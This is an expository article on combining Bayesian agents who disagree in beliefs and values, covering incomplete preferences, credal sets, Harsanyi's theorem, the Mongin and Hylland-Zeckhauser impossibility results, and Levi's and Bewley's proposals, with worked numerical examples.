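# Combining Bayesians who disagree: imprecise beliefs in groups, composite agents and AI systems with several principals

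## What does it mean for Bayesians who disagree to act as one agent?

Bayesian decision theory models a rational agent with one probability distribution, which represents its beliefs, and one utility function, which represents its values. Many decision-makers do not obviously fit this model, because they consist of several such agents or act for several. For example, a panel of doctors has to choose one treatment, and two companies may buy a machine together but want different things from it. Each party can be a good Bayesian and still disagree with the others about both what is likely and what is good. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have asked since the 1970s what preferences such a decision-maker can coherently have, and researchers who think about AI systems with more than one user face the same question.

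### States, acts and utilities

A *state* is a way the world might turn out, such as rain tomorrow or no rain tomorrow. An *act* is something an agent can do, and its outcome depends on the state: someone who leaves the umbrella at home stays dry in one state and gets wet in the other. An agent's *prior* consists of the probabilities it starts from, before it takes in whatever evidence is under discussion. Its *utility function* $u$ gives each outcome a number. The expected utility of an act $f$ is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability $p(s)$ of each state $s$:

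$$EU(f) = \sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s))$$

An agent that ranks acts by this quantity, using its own $p$ and $u$, follows *subjective expected utility* (SEU). "Bayesian" is shorthand here for such an agent. The formula does not determine the prior, so two Bayesians can hold different priors without either having made an arithmetic mistake.

The utility numbers come from preferences over gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose she is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam gets utility 0 and Cardiff gets 1, Bangkok must get 3/4. The end points are arbitrary, so a scale from 1 to 5 with Bangkok at 4 describes the same preferences. Two people can therefore have identical preferences over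 the three cities and all lotteries between them, even if one longs for Cardiff and the other merely minds it least. Any rule that adds up the members' utilities needs information beyond their preferences to decide how one person's scale compares with another's.

### Having no preference

Decision theorists usually start from weak preference. An agent weakly prefers an act $f$ to an act $g$ if it regards $f$ as at least as good as $g$. It strictly prefers $f$ if it weakly prefers $f$ to $g$ but not $g$ to $f$, and it is indifferent if it weakly prefers each to the other. Its preferences are *complete* if, for every pair of acts, it weakly prefers at least one to the other. They are *incomplete* if for some pairs it weakly prefers neither, so that it neither ranks the two acts nor judges them equally good.

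Being indifferent between two options is easy to confuse with being unable to rank them, since neither involves a strict preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a standard test for telling them apart, which is to make one option slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one adds ten pounds to the salary, but someone who cannot rank a career in music against a career in law will probably still be unable to rank them after the same raise.

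A Bayesian's preferences are always complete, because for any two expected utilities, either one is larger or they are equal. But rationality may not require completeness. Under what economists call revealed preference theory, preferences are just patterns of choice, and they are complete because the agent always ends up doing something. Most philosophers think of a preference as a judgement that explains the choice, and many see no reason why a rational agent must have a judgement about every pair of options. A common compromise, which goes back to Richard Jeffrey, requires only that the gaps could be filled without violating the other requirements of rationality.

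### Two forecasts of rain

Amy thinks the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.3, and Bob thinks it is 0.7. They share a purse, value the money in it equally, and care about each extra penny as much as the last. Someone offers them a bet that pays £1 into the purse if it rains. If the bet costs 20p, Amy expects the purse to gain 0.3 × 100p − 20p = 10p, and Bob expects it to gain 50p.

| Price of the bet | Amy's expected gain | Bob's expected gain | The pair |
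|---|---|---|---|
| 20p | +10p | +50p | prefers buying |
| 50p | −20p | +20p | has no ranking |
| 80p | −50p | −10p | prefers refusing |

The top and bottom rows follow from the *ex ante Pareto principle*, which says that if every member, by its own beliefs and values, prefers one act to another, so does the group. ("Ex ante" because the members judge the acts before anyone knows whether it will rain.) The *unanimity ordering* ranks one act above another only when every member does, so it leaves the two acts in the middle row unranked. Dropping the price from 50p to 49p does not change this. Amy now expects to lose 19p and Bob to gain 21p, so they still disagree, and the pair fails the test for indifference. The same holds at every price strictly between 30p and 70p. The two would not agree to sell the bet at such a price either, because Bob would object. A single Bayesian whose utility is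 linear in money, by contrast, always finds at least one side of any bet acceptable.

Amy and Bob each have an exact probability and a firm opinion about the 50p bet. The incompleteness appears only when we treat them as one agent.

A *credal set*, a set of probability distributions that together represent one agent's imprecise belief, can represent the pair's beliefs. The term is Isaac Levi's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests picturing the set as a committee on which each distribution has a seat. Here the set contains two distributions, 0.3 and 0.7, and the pair prefers one act to another when the first has higher expected utility under both. Economists call preferences with this structure Bewley preferences, which *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) describes as an incomplete version of subjective expected utility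 with many priors. The pair responds to new evidence by updating each distribution separately by Bayes' rule. If the members also have different values, the description has to keep each member's probabilities attached to that member's utilities.

Amy and Bob could average their probabilities and act on 0.5, which works rather well in this example. An agent with probability 0.5 buys at 20p and refuses at 80p, as they both want. The only drawback is that it also has an opinion at 49p, which Bob shares and Amy doesn't. (Whether to average conflicting probabilities or keep the whole set is itself disputed.) But averaging works this well because Amy and Bob want the same thing. When members differ in their values as well as their beliefs, impossibility theorems by Hylland and Zeckhauser, Mongin, and others show that a single Bayesian can respect all the shared preferences only by copying one member.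 Allowing members to have imprecise beliefs does not remove the difficulty. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* notes that if each member has a credal set, and no distribution lies in all of them, a planner who obeys the Pareto principle must still give some members no weight. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) also considers members who leave some options unranked, and examines how a group should treat those gaps.

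### Disagreement and thin evidence

A person alone can have gaps in her preferences too, usually for a different reason. After a hundred tosses of a coin, about half of them heads, a probability of 0.5 for heads rests on evidence. For a coin of unknown bias that nobody has tossed, 0.5 mostly reflects a lack of evidence. Defenders of imprecise probabilities represent the first belief by the single number 0.5 and the second by the whole range from 0 to 1. Levi thought that declining to name a number can reflect "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not warrant one, rather than confusion, in a passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. Orthodox Bayesians reply that a single number is enough in both cases, because the two beliefs still respond differently to new evidence. A few more tosses will change the second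 belief a good deal and the first hardly at all.

Amy and Bob don't necessarily lack evidence in this way. They could have studied the same charts for years and weighed them differently. The set containing 0.3 and 0.7 could also describe a lone forecaster with two models and no grounds for choosing between them, but in the pair's case each number is a different person's probability. Amy can bet against Bob, argue with him or sign a contract with him, and any of these might change what the pair ends up doing. The distributions in a lone forecaster's credal set can't interact in these ways. So an argument that imprecision will disappear because the parties can trade it away doesn't apply to the untossed coin, though it may be a good argument about Amy and Bob.

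More evidence can narrow either kind of set, but it doesn't do so reliably. If the distributions in a forecaster's set give a hypothesis the full range of probabilities from 0 to 1, they generally still span that range after she updates each of them. Philosophers call this problem belief inertia.

### Where composite agents turn up

The most familiar case is a group of people. Seidenfeld (2012), in *Extending Bayesian Theory to Cooperative Groups*, describes a clinical trial that used a rule very like the unanimity ordering. The trial, which Joseph Kadane reported in 1996, compared two drugs, verapamil and nitroprusside, for controlling blood pressure during open-heart surgery. Five experts stated their prior opinions on how 16 types of patient would respond. They shared the goal of keeping a patient's pressure close to 80 mmHg over 30 minutes. As each patient arrived, the researchers updated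 all five opinions on the data so far. If all five then favoured the same drug for that patient, the researchers assigned it. If they split, either drug was acceptable, and the researchers chose the assignment that would make the result most informative, for instance by evening out the two arms of the trial.

So a group can act on incomplete preferences, provided that something else settles the choices its members do not. The trial was a fairly easy case, though, because it enrolled 49 patients and the experts disagreed only about facts.

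The members can also be parts of one mind. Levi argued that an individual can be in conflict in the same way as a committee, and that sets of probabilities describe both. Richard Bradley calls the members of such a set "avatars". On a reading that James Joyce credits to Adam Elga, each avatar is fully opinionated, and the person's state of belief is that of the whole committee. Such parts are called *subagents* when they help determine what the whole does. It is unclear how literally to take them. If they are only a way of describing someone who has not made up her mind, they cannot strike bargains, just as the distributions for the untossed coin cannot. A machine built from separate decision-making components would have subagents in a much more literal sense.

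The remaining setting has one agent and several *principals*, the parties on whose behalf it acts. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, consider individuals, companies or states that build or buy an agent together. The agent might be a robot, a corporation or a web-based AI system, as long as it follows a policy, which is a rule for choosing its next action (possibly at random) based on everything it has observed and done so far. Each principal has its own view of how the environment works and its own utility function, and the principals choose the policy before the agent starts. Critch and Russell look for Pareto-optimal policies, meaning that no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another, where each principal judges by its own beliefs and utility function. They show that an agent which always maximises the same weighted sum of the principals'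 utilities can fail to be Pareto-optimal when the principals' priors differ.

They also assume that the principals know one another's priors and have stopped revising them in response. Critch and Russell say that this assumption is critical. It is also a strong one, because real principals who learned that their partner saw the world very differently might well reconsider, which would leave less disagreement for the agent to deal with.

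The word *member* covers subagents and principals alike, and a *composite agent* is one whose choices several members determine.

### Three things that could happen

Suppose Amy and Bob have to go on acting together for years. Their preferences as a pair might stay incomplete. They would still have to take or decline the 50p bet whenever it was offered, perhaps by sticking with the status quo or tossing a coin, much as the trial had its own rule for patients on whom the experts split. The incompleteness would show only over a series of choices, when moving the price by a penny made no difference to how they chose.

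The pair's preferences could also become complete without being based on any single prior. Suppose Amy and Bob no longer share a purse, so each cares only about their own money, and there is £1 to hand out tomorrow. One plan gives it to Amy if the day is dry and to Bob if it rains. Each thinks this plan has a 0.7 chance of paying them, so each expects 70p from it and prefers it to a guaranteed 50p each. The *ex ante utilitarian rule* maximises a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, each computed with that member's own probabilities. With equal weights, it scores the plan at 140 and the even split at 100. The rule gives every act a score, so the pair's preferences are complete.

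This rule, however, does not determine a single probability for rain. A pound for Amy counts for 0.7 if the day is dry and 0.3 if it rains, and a pound for Bob the reverse. We could describe the pair as an agent with a probability of 0.5 for rain that values Amy's money more on dry days. We could also choose 0.4 and adjust the values to fit, and the ranking of acts would be the same. A utility function in which the value of an outcome may depend on the state is called *state-dependent*, and standard SEU rules it out. *Fair social decision under uncertainty and belief…* gives a similar example with sun and rain, and credits Chambers and Hayashi with tracing the impossibility theorems to the fact that respecting unanimous ex ante preferences makes the group's standard of welfare depend on the state.

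The pair might also become a single Bayesian, with one prior and one utility function that stays the same whatever the weather. Bob could defer to Amy on everything, they could talk until they held the same probability, or, while they share a purse, they could settle on 0.5. This last case shows that it can be hard to tell a single Bayesian from a composite that is merely complete. On bets for the shared purse, the ex ante utilitarian rule with equal weights leads to the same choices as a probability of 0.5, which are to buy below 50p and sell above it. The choices differ only when the money can go to Amy in one kind of weather and to Bob in the other.

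## Can one Bayesian stand in for several who disagree?

A single Bayesian can stand in for Amy and Bob while they share a purse, because they disagree only about the weather. One can also stand in for members who agree about the probabilities but want different things. The impossibility theorems apply when members differ in both their probabilities and their goals, as they do in most real groups. Economists and statisticians proved several versions between 1979 and 1995, under different assumptions.

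### Members who agree about one thing

The economist John Harsanyi dealt with shared probabilities in 1955. In his theorem, as Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, states it, the members and the group all rank lotteries with known chances by expected utility, and the group prefers one lottery to another whenever every member does. It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant:

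$$u_0(x) = a_1u_1(x) + \dots + a_nu_n(x) + b$$

This is because the group's expected utility and each member's expected utility are all averages weighted by probability. Suppose that one indivisible prize can go to either of two people, each of whom assigns utility 1 to getting it and 0 to missing out. A fair coin toss gives each of them an expected utility of 1/2. A group that maximises expected utility must value the toss halfway between its values for the two outright gifts. The same holds for every other lottery, so the group's utility must rise in a straight line with each member's.

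This conclusion implies that a group that counts the two people equally is indifferent between tossing the coin and handing the prize to one of them, although many people would call the toss fairer. Peter Diamond made this objection in 1967, and Zuber notes that the conclusion leaves no room for the group to dislike inequality in expected utilities. The theorem also doesn't determine the weights.

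Members who share a prior $p$ can use the same rule when the chances are unknown. The group adopts $p$, adds the members' utilities with fixed weights, and maximises the expected value of the sum.

Now let the members share a utility function $u$ and hold different priors $p_1, \dots, p_n$. A weighted sum of their expected utilities can be rearranged:

$$\sum_i a_i \sum_s p_i(s)\,u(f(s)) = \sum_s \Big(\sum_i a_i\,p_i(s)\Big)\,u(f(s))$$

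If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, the expression in brackets is a probability distribution called a *linear pool*, a weighted arithmetic average of the members' probabilities. If every member prefers $f$ to $g$, the weighted sum is larger for $f$, so a Bayesian who uses any linear pool and the shared utilities prefers $f$ too. For Amy and Bob, a Bayesian with the same utilities and any probability from 0.3 to 0.7 keeps every preference they have in common.

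### Dick and Jane

Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish published the simplest version of the impossibility in 1989. It concerns two Bayesians, Dick and Jane, who face an uncertain event $E$ and three prizes. Both rank the prizes in the same order, so we can give the worst prize utility 0 and the best prize utility 1. They disagree about the probability of $E$, which Dick puts at 0.1 and Jane at 0.3, and about the utility of the middle prize $r$, which Dick puts at 0.1 and Jane at 0.4.

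Two acts each lead to a lottery with known chances once it is clear whether $E$ has happened. Any remaining chance goes to the worst prize.

| Act | If $E$ happens | If $E$ does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| $f$ | $r$ with chance 0.8, best prize with chance 0.01 | best prize with chance 0.045 |
| $g$ | best prize with chance 0.215 | $r$ with chance 0.2 |

For Dick, the expected utility of $f$ is 0.1 × (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.01) + 0.9 × 0.045 = 0.0495. The other values are calculated the same way. The last row shows a Bayesian who averages their opinions, with a probability of 0.2 for $E$ and a utility of 0.25 for $r$.

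| | Expected utility of $f$ | Expected utility of $g$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dick (0.1, 0.1) | 0.0495 | 0.0395 | +0.010 |
| Jane (0.3, 0.4) | 0.1305 | 0.1205 | +0.010 |
| Average (0.2, 0.25) | 0.0780 | 0.0830 | −0.005 |

So Dick and Jane both prefer $f$, and their average prefers $g$. They like $f$ for opposite reasons. Jane thinks $f$ is better than $g$ if $E$ happens, because she values $r$ highly, and worse if it doesn't. Dick thinks $f$ is worse if $E$ happens and better if it doesn't, and he is fairly sure that it won't. (Some economists doubt that a group should respect an agreement of this kind at all.)

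Averaging the probabilities differently would not help. For anyone who values $r$ at 0.25, $g$ is better by 0.005 whether or not $E$ happens, so the probability of $E$ does not affect the choice. Even if the pair deferred to Dick entirely about the facts and averaged only their values, they would still choose an act that neither of them wants.

### Why no other compromise works

We can picture each possible Bayesian as a point in a square, with the probability $p$ of $E$ on one axis and the utility $u$ of $r$ on the other. A group that respects shared preferences has to rank the three prizes as Dick and Jane do, so its own point must lie somewhere in this square. For the two acts in the example,

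$$EU(f) - EU(g) = (p - 0.2)(u - 0.25) - 0.005$$

This difference is zero along a hyperbola centred on the average (0.2, 0.25). Jane lies beyond the upper right branch and Dick beyond the lower left one, and Bayesians in both regions prefer $f$. Every Bayesian between the branches, including one at the average, prefers $g$.

We can get other curves by changing the chances of the prizes, which lets us make the difference in expected utility between two acts proportional to any expression of the form $A + Bp + Cu + Dpu$. Acts chosen this way rule out every compromise except adopting Dick's own probability and utility, or Jane's.

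If a compromise doesn't lie on the line segment between Dick and Jane, some straight line separates it from both of them. We can choose two acts with $D = 0$ so that this line is the boundary between preferring one and preferring the other. Dick and Jane then both prefer the same act, while the compromise ranks the other higher.

That leaves compromises on the segment, at some point $(p_0, u_0)$ strictly between the two. For these we choose acts whose difference is proportional to

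$$(p - p_0)(u - u_0) - k$$

where $k$ is a small positive number. Jane has a higher $p$ and a higher $u$ than the compromise, and Dick has a lower $p$ and a lower $u$, so the product is positive for both. At the compromise itself the product is zero. If $k$ is small enough, Dick and Jane both prefer the first act and the compromise prefers the second. (If the member with the higher probability had the lower utility, the product would be negative for both, and we would reverse its sign.)

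Only the two ends of the segment survive. The group can copy Dick's probability and utility or copy Jane's.

The argument also shows why agreement on one thing is enough to allow a compromise. If Dick and Jane had the same probability for $E$, the segment would be vertical and the product would be zero for both of them and for the compromise, so no hyperbola of this kind could separate the compromise from them. The points along the segment would then be Harsanyi's weighted sums. If Dick and Jane had equal utilities instead, the points would be the linear pools.

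With equal weights, the ex ante utilitarian rule prefers $f$. But it values $r$ at about 0.33 of the best prize if $E$ happens and about 0.23 if it does not, because Jane, who likes $r$ more, also thinks $E$ more likely and so has more influence if it happens. Letting utilities depend on the state can therefore avoid the impossibility. However, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1991) found in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* that compromises between two Bayesians remain rare if we can identify each one's state-dependent utilities.

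### Procedures for pooling opinions

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, had reached a similar conclusion ten years earlier with a different argument. They asked what general procedure could turn any collection of individual opinions into a group opinion. For example, a committee might have its scientists settle the probabilities and its elected members settle the values, under rules that everyone accepted beforehand.

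Hylland and Zeckhauser assumed that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values. They also required the group to maximise expected utility, to respect the Pareto principle, and to adopt the members' beliefs if all members hold the same ones. They proved that under these conditions one member dictates the group's beliefs.

For two members, the argument about Dick and Jane shows how such a dictator arises. For any one pair of opinions, the group has to copy either Dick or Jane in full. Suppose it copies Dick. If both members then change their values but keep their beliefs, the group still has Dick's beliefs, because its beliefs depend only on theirs. It must therefore copy Dick's new values too. If their beliefs then change while their values stay the same, the same reasoning forces the group to adopt Dick's new beliefs. Repeating these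 steps covers every pair of opinions they might hold, so the group always copies Dick.

Without separate pooling, the group could copy Dick for some pairs of opinions and Jane for others. That is hardly a compromise, but neither of them would always dictate the group's opinions. A group might object that it has only one set of opinions to combine and doesn't need a rule for all the others. This objection works against Hylland and Zeckhauser's result but not against the result about Dick and Jane, which concerns a single pair of opinions and assumes nothing about how the group forms its own.

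### More than two members

Philippe Mongin, a philosopher and economist, extended the result for a single set of opinions to groups of any size. One of his examples is an insurer who asks a panel of experts to rank several designs for a new policy. The insurer doesn't know how to elicit probabilities, so he has only the rankings. He has no obvious reason to overrule the experts when they all agree. Because he is one person, it is also natural to expect his own ranking to be Bayesian.

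In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) proved that a Bayesian standing in for several experts usually can't satisfy both demands unless he copies one of them. The proof uses Leonard Savage's version of decision theory, which has no lotteries with known chances and instead assumes that events can be divided into ever less likely ones. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin repeats the argument with lotteries, which makes it short enough to give here.

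Suppose that the group is a Bayesian with probabilities $p_0$ and utilities $u_0$, and set everyone's utility for one reference prize to zero. A relative of Harsanyi's theorem shows that the group's expected utility must be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, with non-negative weights $a_i$. Apply this to an act that yields $x$ in state $s$ and the reference prize in every other state:

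$$p_0(s)\,u_0(x) = \sum_i a_i\,p_i(s)\,u_i(x)$$

Then apply it to an act that yields $x$ in every state:

$$u_0(x) = \sum_i a_i\,u_i(x)$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives, for every state and every $x$,

$$\sum_i a_i\,\big[p_0(s) - p_i(s)\big]\,u_i(x) = 0$$

This equation must hold for every $x$. Suppose that the members' utility functions are *affinely independent*, meaning that no member's utility function is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant (where weights may be negative). Then the terms cannot cancel, so each must be zero. For every member, either $a_i = 0$ or $p_i = p_0$, so every member with any weight has the same probabilities as the group. If all the members' probabilities differ, only one member has any weight, and the group has that member's beliefs and values.

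Affine independence formalizes the idea that the members' tastes are diverse. Mongin shows that it holds exactly when, for each member, there are two lotteries between which only that member has a preference. By a parallel argument, if no member's probability distribution is a weighted sum of the others', the group must adopt one member's utility function.

The ex ante Pareto principle, also known as weak Pareto, is enough for these conclusions. Strong Pareto also covers cases in which some members strictly prefer $f$ and the rest are indifferent, and even a group that copies one member violates it. Suppose the group copies Dick and must choose between winning the best prize if $E$ happens and winning it with a known chance of 0.1. Dick gives $E$ a probability of 0.1, so he is indifferent, and so is the group. But Jane gives $E$ a probability of 0.3 and strictly prefers to bet on it, so strong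 Pareto requires the group to prefer that bet too. With members as diverse as these, no Bayesian satisfies strong Pareto.

| | Hylland and Zeckhauser | Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish | Mongin |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they look for | one procedure for all possible opinions | a compromise between two given members | a compromise among any number of given members |
| Separate pooling of beliefs and values | assumed | not assumed | not assumed |
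| How members must differ | the procedure must also work when they differ | in both probabilities and utilities | independent probabilities and utilities |
| What remains | one member dictates the beliefs | the two members themselves | one member under weak Pareto, nothing under strong Pareto |

### Exceptions

With two members, no genuine compromise exists if their probabilities differ and their utilities are neither equivalent nor exactly opposed. With three or more, the independence conditions that rule out compromise are much more demanding, and genuine compromises exist when these conditions fail.

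Suppose Sam joins Dick and Jane. He gives $E$ a probability of 0.05 and values $r$ at 0.55. A Bayesian who averages the three members' opinions gives $E$ a probability of 0.15 and values $r$ at 0.35, which match nobody's. Yet this Bayesian's expected utility for every act involving these prizes and this event is exactly the average of the three members' expected utilities. The average Bayesian therefore respects all the preferences they share, even under strong Pareto.

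This works because probability and utility are uncorrelated across the three members when we weight them equally. Of Dick and Jane, the one who thinks $E$ more likely also likes $r$ more, and no weighting that includes both can remove that correlation. Sam offsets it because he thinks $E$ unlikely and likes $r$ a lot. If he had given $E$ a probability of 0.5 and $r$ a utility of 0.7, ranking the three members by probability or by utility would have given the same order, and only copying one of them would have worked.

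We should not rely much on this exception. The weights come from the arithmetic, not from fairness or expertise. If Sam lowered his value for $r$ to 0.45, equal weights would stop working, and the group would have to reweight its members because one person's tastes had changed. The exception also needs a small set of outcomes. Three prizes allow at most two affinely independent utility functions, which is why a group with a third member could escape the theorem. With a fourth prize, the impossibility returns for almost any values Dick, Jane and Sam might place on it. A large group choosing among a few outcomes has better prospects, because its members' utilities cannot all be affinely independent.

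The remaining exception for two members is total conflict. Suppose Amy and Bob have separate purses again and can only pass money back and forth, so whatever one gains the other loses. Their probabilities for rain are still 0.3 and 0.7. If Bob receives $x$ from Amy when it rains and pays her $y$ when it's dry, he expects to gain $0.7x - 0.3y$ and she expects to gain $0.7y - 0.3x$. Adding a fifth of her expected gain to his gives

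$$0.64x - 0.16y = 0.8\,(0.8x - 0.2y)$$

So a Bayesian who wants Bob to win and gives rain a probability of 0.8 will approve every bet that both of them want to make. This Bayesian is more confident of rain than either Amy or Bob, so it copies neither. But it shares Bob's values completely, so Amy is unlikely to see it as a compromise. Dick and Jane are not in this position, since both prefer the best prize to the worst.

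### Giving up expected utility

The group might try to avoid this problem by following another theory of choice. Many of these theories allow for people who dislike uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. In the best known, by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, an agent has a credal set and values each act at its lowest expected utility over the distributions in that set. Unlike Bewley preferences, these preferences are complete.

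Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2007), in *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty*, considered a wide class of theories that includes this one and found that preferences are harder to combine under them. If the members' tastes are diverse, any member who is not neutral towards uncertainty must either dictate the group's preferences or have no influence on them, even when all the members have the same credal set.

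A version of their example uses the indivisible prize again. An urn contains one ball, red or black, and neither of two people has any idea which, so each has a credal set that contains every probability of red from 0 to 1. Under one plan, the first person gets the prize if the ball is red and the second gets it if the ball is black. Each values this plan by its worst case, which is zero. Tossing a fair coin for the prize gives each an expected utility of 1/2, so both strictly prefer the coin.

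But a group that weights the two people equally doesn't care which of them gets the prize. Whatever the colour of the ball, the group finds the plan's outcome exactly as good as the coin toss. If the group judges acts by their outcomes, it must be indifferent between the plan and the coin, which contradicts the unanimous preference for the coin. Restricting the Pareto principle to members who share their beliefs would not help, because the two people's beliefs are identical here.

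The group could avoid the impossibility by giving up monotonicity, the condition that one act is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state. Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2005) showed in *On the impossibility of preference aggregation under uncertainty* that aggregation becomes possible again without a weak form of this condition. In the example, the group would then prefer the coin toss even though it knows it will regard the plan's result as just as good, whichever ball is in the urn. That seems a strange preference, though someone who cares about fair procedure might defend it.

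Zuber extended the impossibility to an even larger class of theories. He assumed that the members and the group have complete, transitive, continuous and monotonic preferences and follow expected utility when the chances are known. He left open how they deal with unknown probabilities. If the members' tastes are diverse and the group obeys strong Pareto, then all the members must be Bayesians with the same beliefs. The group's utility is then a weighted sum of theirs, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Philippe Mongin and Marcus Pivato independently reached the same conclusion in 2015.

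Zuber's assumptions give the group much freedom in how it treats uncertainty, but still require it to rank every pair of acts. Dick and Jane can respect all the preferences they share if they drop this requirement and don't rank the pairs on which they disagree.

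## What remains if the group keeps only the preferences all members share?

The unanimity ordering ranks $f$ above $g$ because Dick and Jane both do. It has the usual properties of Bayesian preferences except completeness. If both members prefer $f$ to $g$ and $g$ to $h$, both prefer $f$ to $h$, so the group's preferences are transitive. If both prefer $f$ to $g$, both also prefer a coin toss between $f$ and $h$ to a coin toss between $g$ and $h$, so the group satisfies the independence condition central to expected utility theory.

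The ordering can even satisfy strong Pareto, which no Bayesian could do for Dick and Jane. It does so if the group weakly prefers one act to another whenever every member does. The group then prefers betting on $E$ to a known 0.1 chance of the same prize, because Jane does and Dick is indifferent.

But the ordering may rank very few acts. A new member can remove rankings but never add one, so a large and varied group may agree on little beyond the obvious.

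McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, proved a version of Harsanyi's theorem in which the group still adds up its members' utilities, but a utility can be a list of numbers. One list is at least as good as another only if it is at least as high in every place. The sum gives the unanimity ordering if each member's utility has its own place in the list. If two members share a place, a gain for one can make up for a loss to the other. The unanimity ordering is therefore an extreme case, in which the group never weighs one member's interests against another's.

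### Two points with nothing between them

We can represent a group's shared preferences by a set $M$ that contains one pair $(p, u)$ for each member. The group prefers $f$ to $g$ when

$$EU_{p,u}(f) > EU_{p,u}(g) \quad \text{for every } (p,u) \text{ in } M$$

For Dick and Jane, the set of pairs $(p, u)$ is {(0.1, 0.1), (0.3, 0.4)}, where $p$ is the probability of $E$ and $u$ is the utility of the middle prize $r$.

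When Amy and Bob share a purse, we could add every probability between 0.3 and 0.7 to their set without changing any of the pair's preferences, because a Bayesian with any of these probabilities would have all of those preferences too. The resulting interval is *convex*, meaning that it contains every average of its members.

Dick and Jane's set can't be filled in this way, so it has to remain two separate points and is neither convex nor connected. The straight lines and hyperbolas in the impossibility argument show that every other point in the square conflicts with some preference that Dick and Jane share. If we add the average (0.2, 0.25), for instance, the group loses its preference for $f$.

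This is awkward for theories of imprecise belief that require convex sets, of which Levi's is the best known. Levi points out in *Pareto unanimity and consensus* (1997) that convexity causes no trouble when members differ only in their probabilities or only in their utilities, because the shared preferences then lead to exactly the sets of averages he had recommended. The conflict arises when members differ in both.

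### Levi's averages and three groups

Levi takes all averages of the members' probabilities and, separately, all averages of their utilities, and treats every combination of the two as permissible. For Dick and Jane, any probability from 0.1 to 0.3 can be combined with any utility from 0.1 to 0.4. These combinations form a rectangle within the square, and Dick and Jane are at opposite corners of the rectangle. An option is *E-admissible* if it has the highest expected utility under at least one permissible combination, and Levi allows a group to choose only E-admissible options.

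In their 1989 paper, Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish tested this proposal by placing two more people, Tom and Mary, at the other corners.

| Member | Probability of $E$ | Utility of $r$ | $EU(f) - EU(g)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dick | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.01 |
| Jane | 0.3 | 0.4 | +0.01 |
| Tom | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.02 |
| Mary | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

Dick and Jane both prefer $f$, Tom and Mary both prefer $g$, and the four together have no shared preference between the two acts. All three groups have the same range of probabilities and the same range of utilities, so Levi's proposal gives them the same rectangle of probability-utility pairs. Some pairs in the rectangle give $f$ the higher expected utility and others give it to $g$, so both acts are E-admissible for every group. The proposal therefore allows Dick and Jane to choose $g$, and Tom and Mary to choose $f$, even though both members of each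 couple prefer the other act.

The proposal works well for the group of four. The difference in expected utility between two acts is linear in the probability when the utility of $r$ is fixed, and linear in the utility of $r$ when the probability is fixed, so its smallest value in the rectangle occurs at a corner. If all four people prefer one act to another, that act therefore has higher expected utility at every point in the rectangle, and the rectangle represents exactly the preferences the four share. Applied to Dick and Jane alone, the proposal also requires the agreement of the two people at the other corners, who aren't in the group, so it can leave out preferences that Dick and Jane share.

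Levi accepts that his rule can override a shared preference. As Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish report, he replies that a consensus should rest on shared reasons. Dick and Jane both prefer $f$ but disagree about why it is better. If they agreed to value $r$ at 0.25, both would switch to $g$, whatever they thought about $E$. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016) likewise distinguishes agreement on both preferences and reasons from agreement on preferences alone.

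This reply makes most sense if we think of the set as a list of positions the group might eventually adopt. A committee that expects to go on discussing the value of $r$ has some reason to keep $g$ as an option. The reply is less convincing if Dick and Jane have to choose today and neither expects to change their mind. If they chose $g$, they would be acting on a compromise neither accepts, and both would expect to be worse off.

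### One utility function and many priors

A group might try a smaller departure from Bayesian theory by adopting one utility function and leaving only its beliefs imprecise. It would then have Bewley preferences (named after the economist Truman Bewley), like Amy and Bob when they share a purse. With a utility function $u$ and a credal set $P$, it weakly prefers $f$ to $g$ when

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)) \ge \sum_s p(s)\,u(g(s)) \quad \text{for every } p \text{ in } P$$

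This doesn't help Dick and Jane. If they settled on 0.25 for $r$, the group would prefer $g$ under every prior it might keep, so it wouldn't even be undecided.

Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, proved that the failure is general. Their theorem allows the members to have imprecise beliefs too and, like Mongin's, assumes that the members' tastes are diverse. The full Pareto principle then requires the group to weakly prefer an act whenever every member does, by the definition above. Groups with Bewley preferences satisfy it exactly when

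$$u_0 = \sum_i \theta_i u_i + \gamma \qquad \text{and} \qquad P_0 \subseteq \bigcap_{i:\,\theta_i > 0} P_i$$

where the weights $\theta_i$ are non-negative and not all zero, and $\gamma$ is a constant. The equation on the left is Harsanyi's weighted sum. The condition on the right says that the group may use only priors that every member with positive weight considers plausible.

Suppose the European Commission has to judge a climate policy on behalf of the French and British governments. France thinks the probability that warming reaches 4°C under the policy is between 10% and 50%, and Britain thinks it is between 40% and 60%. If the Commission gives weight to both views, it must use only the range they share, from 40% to 50%.

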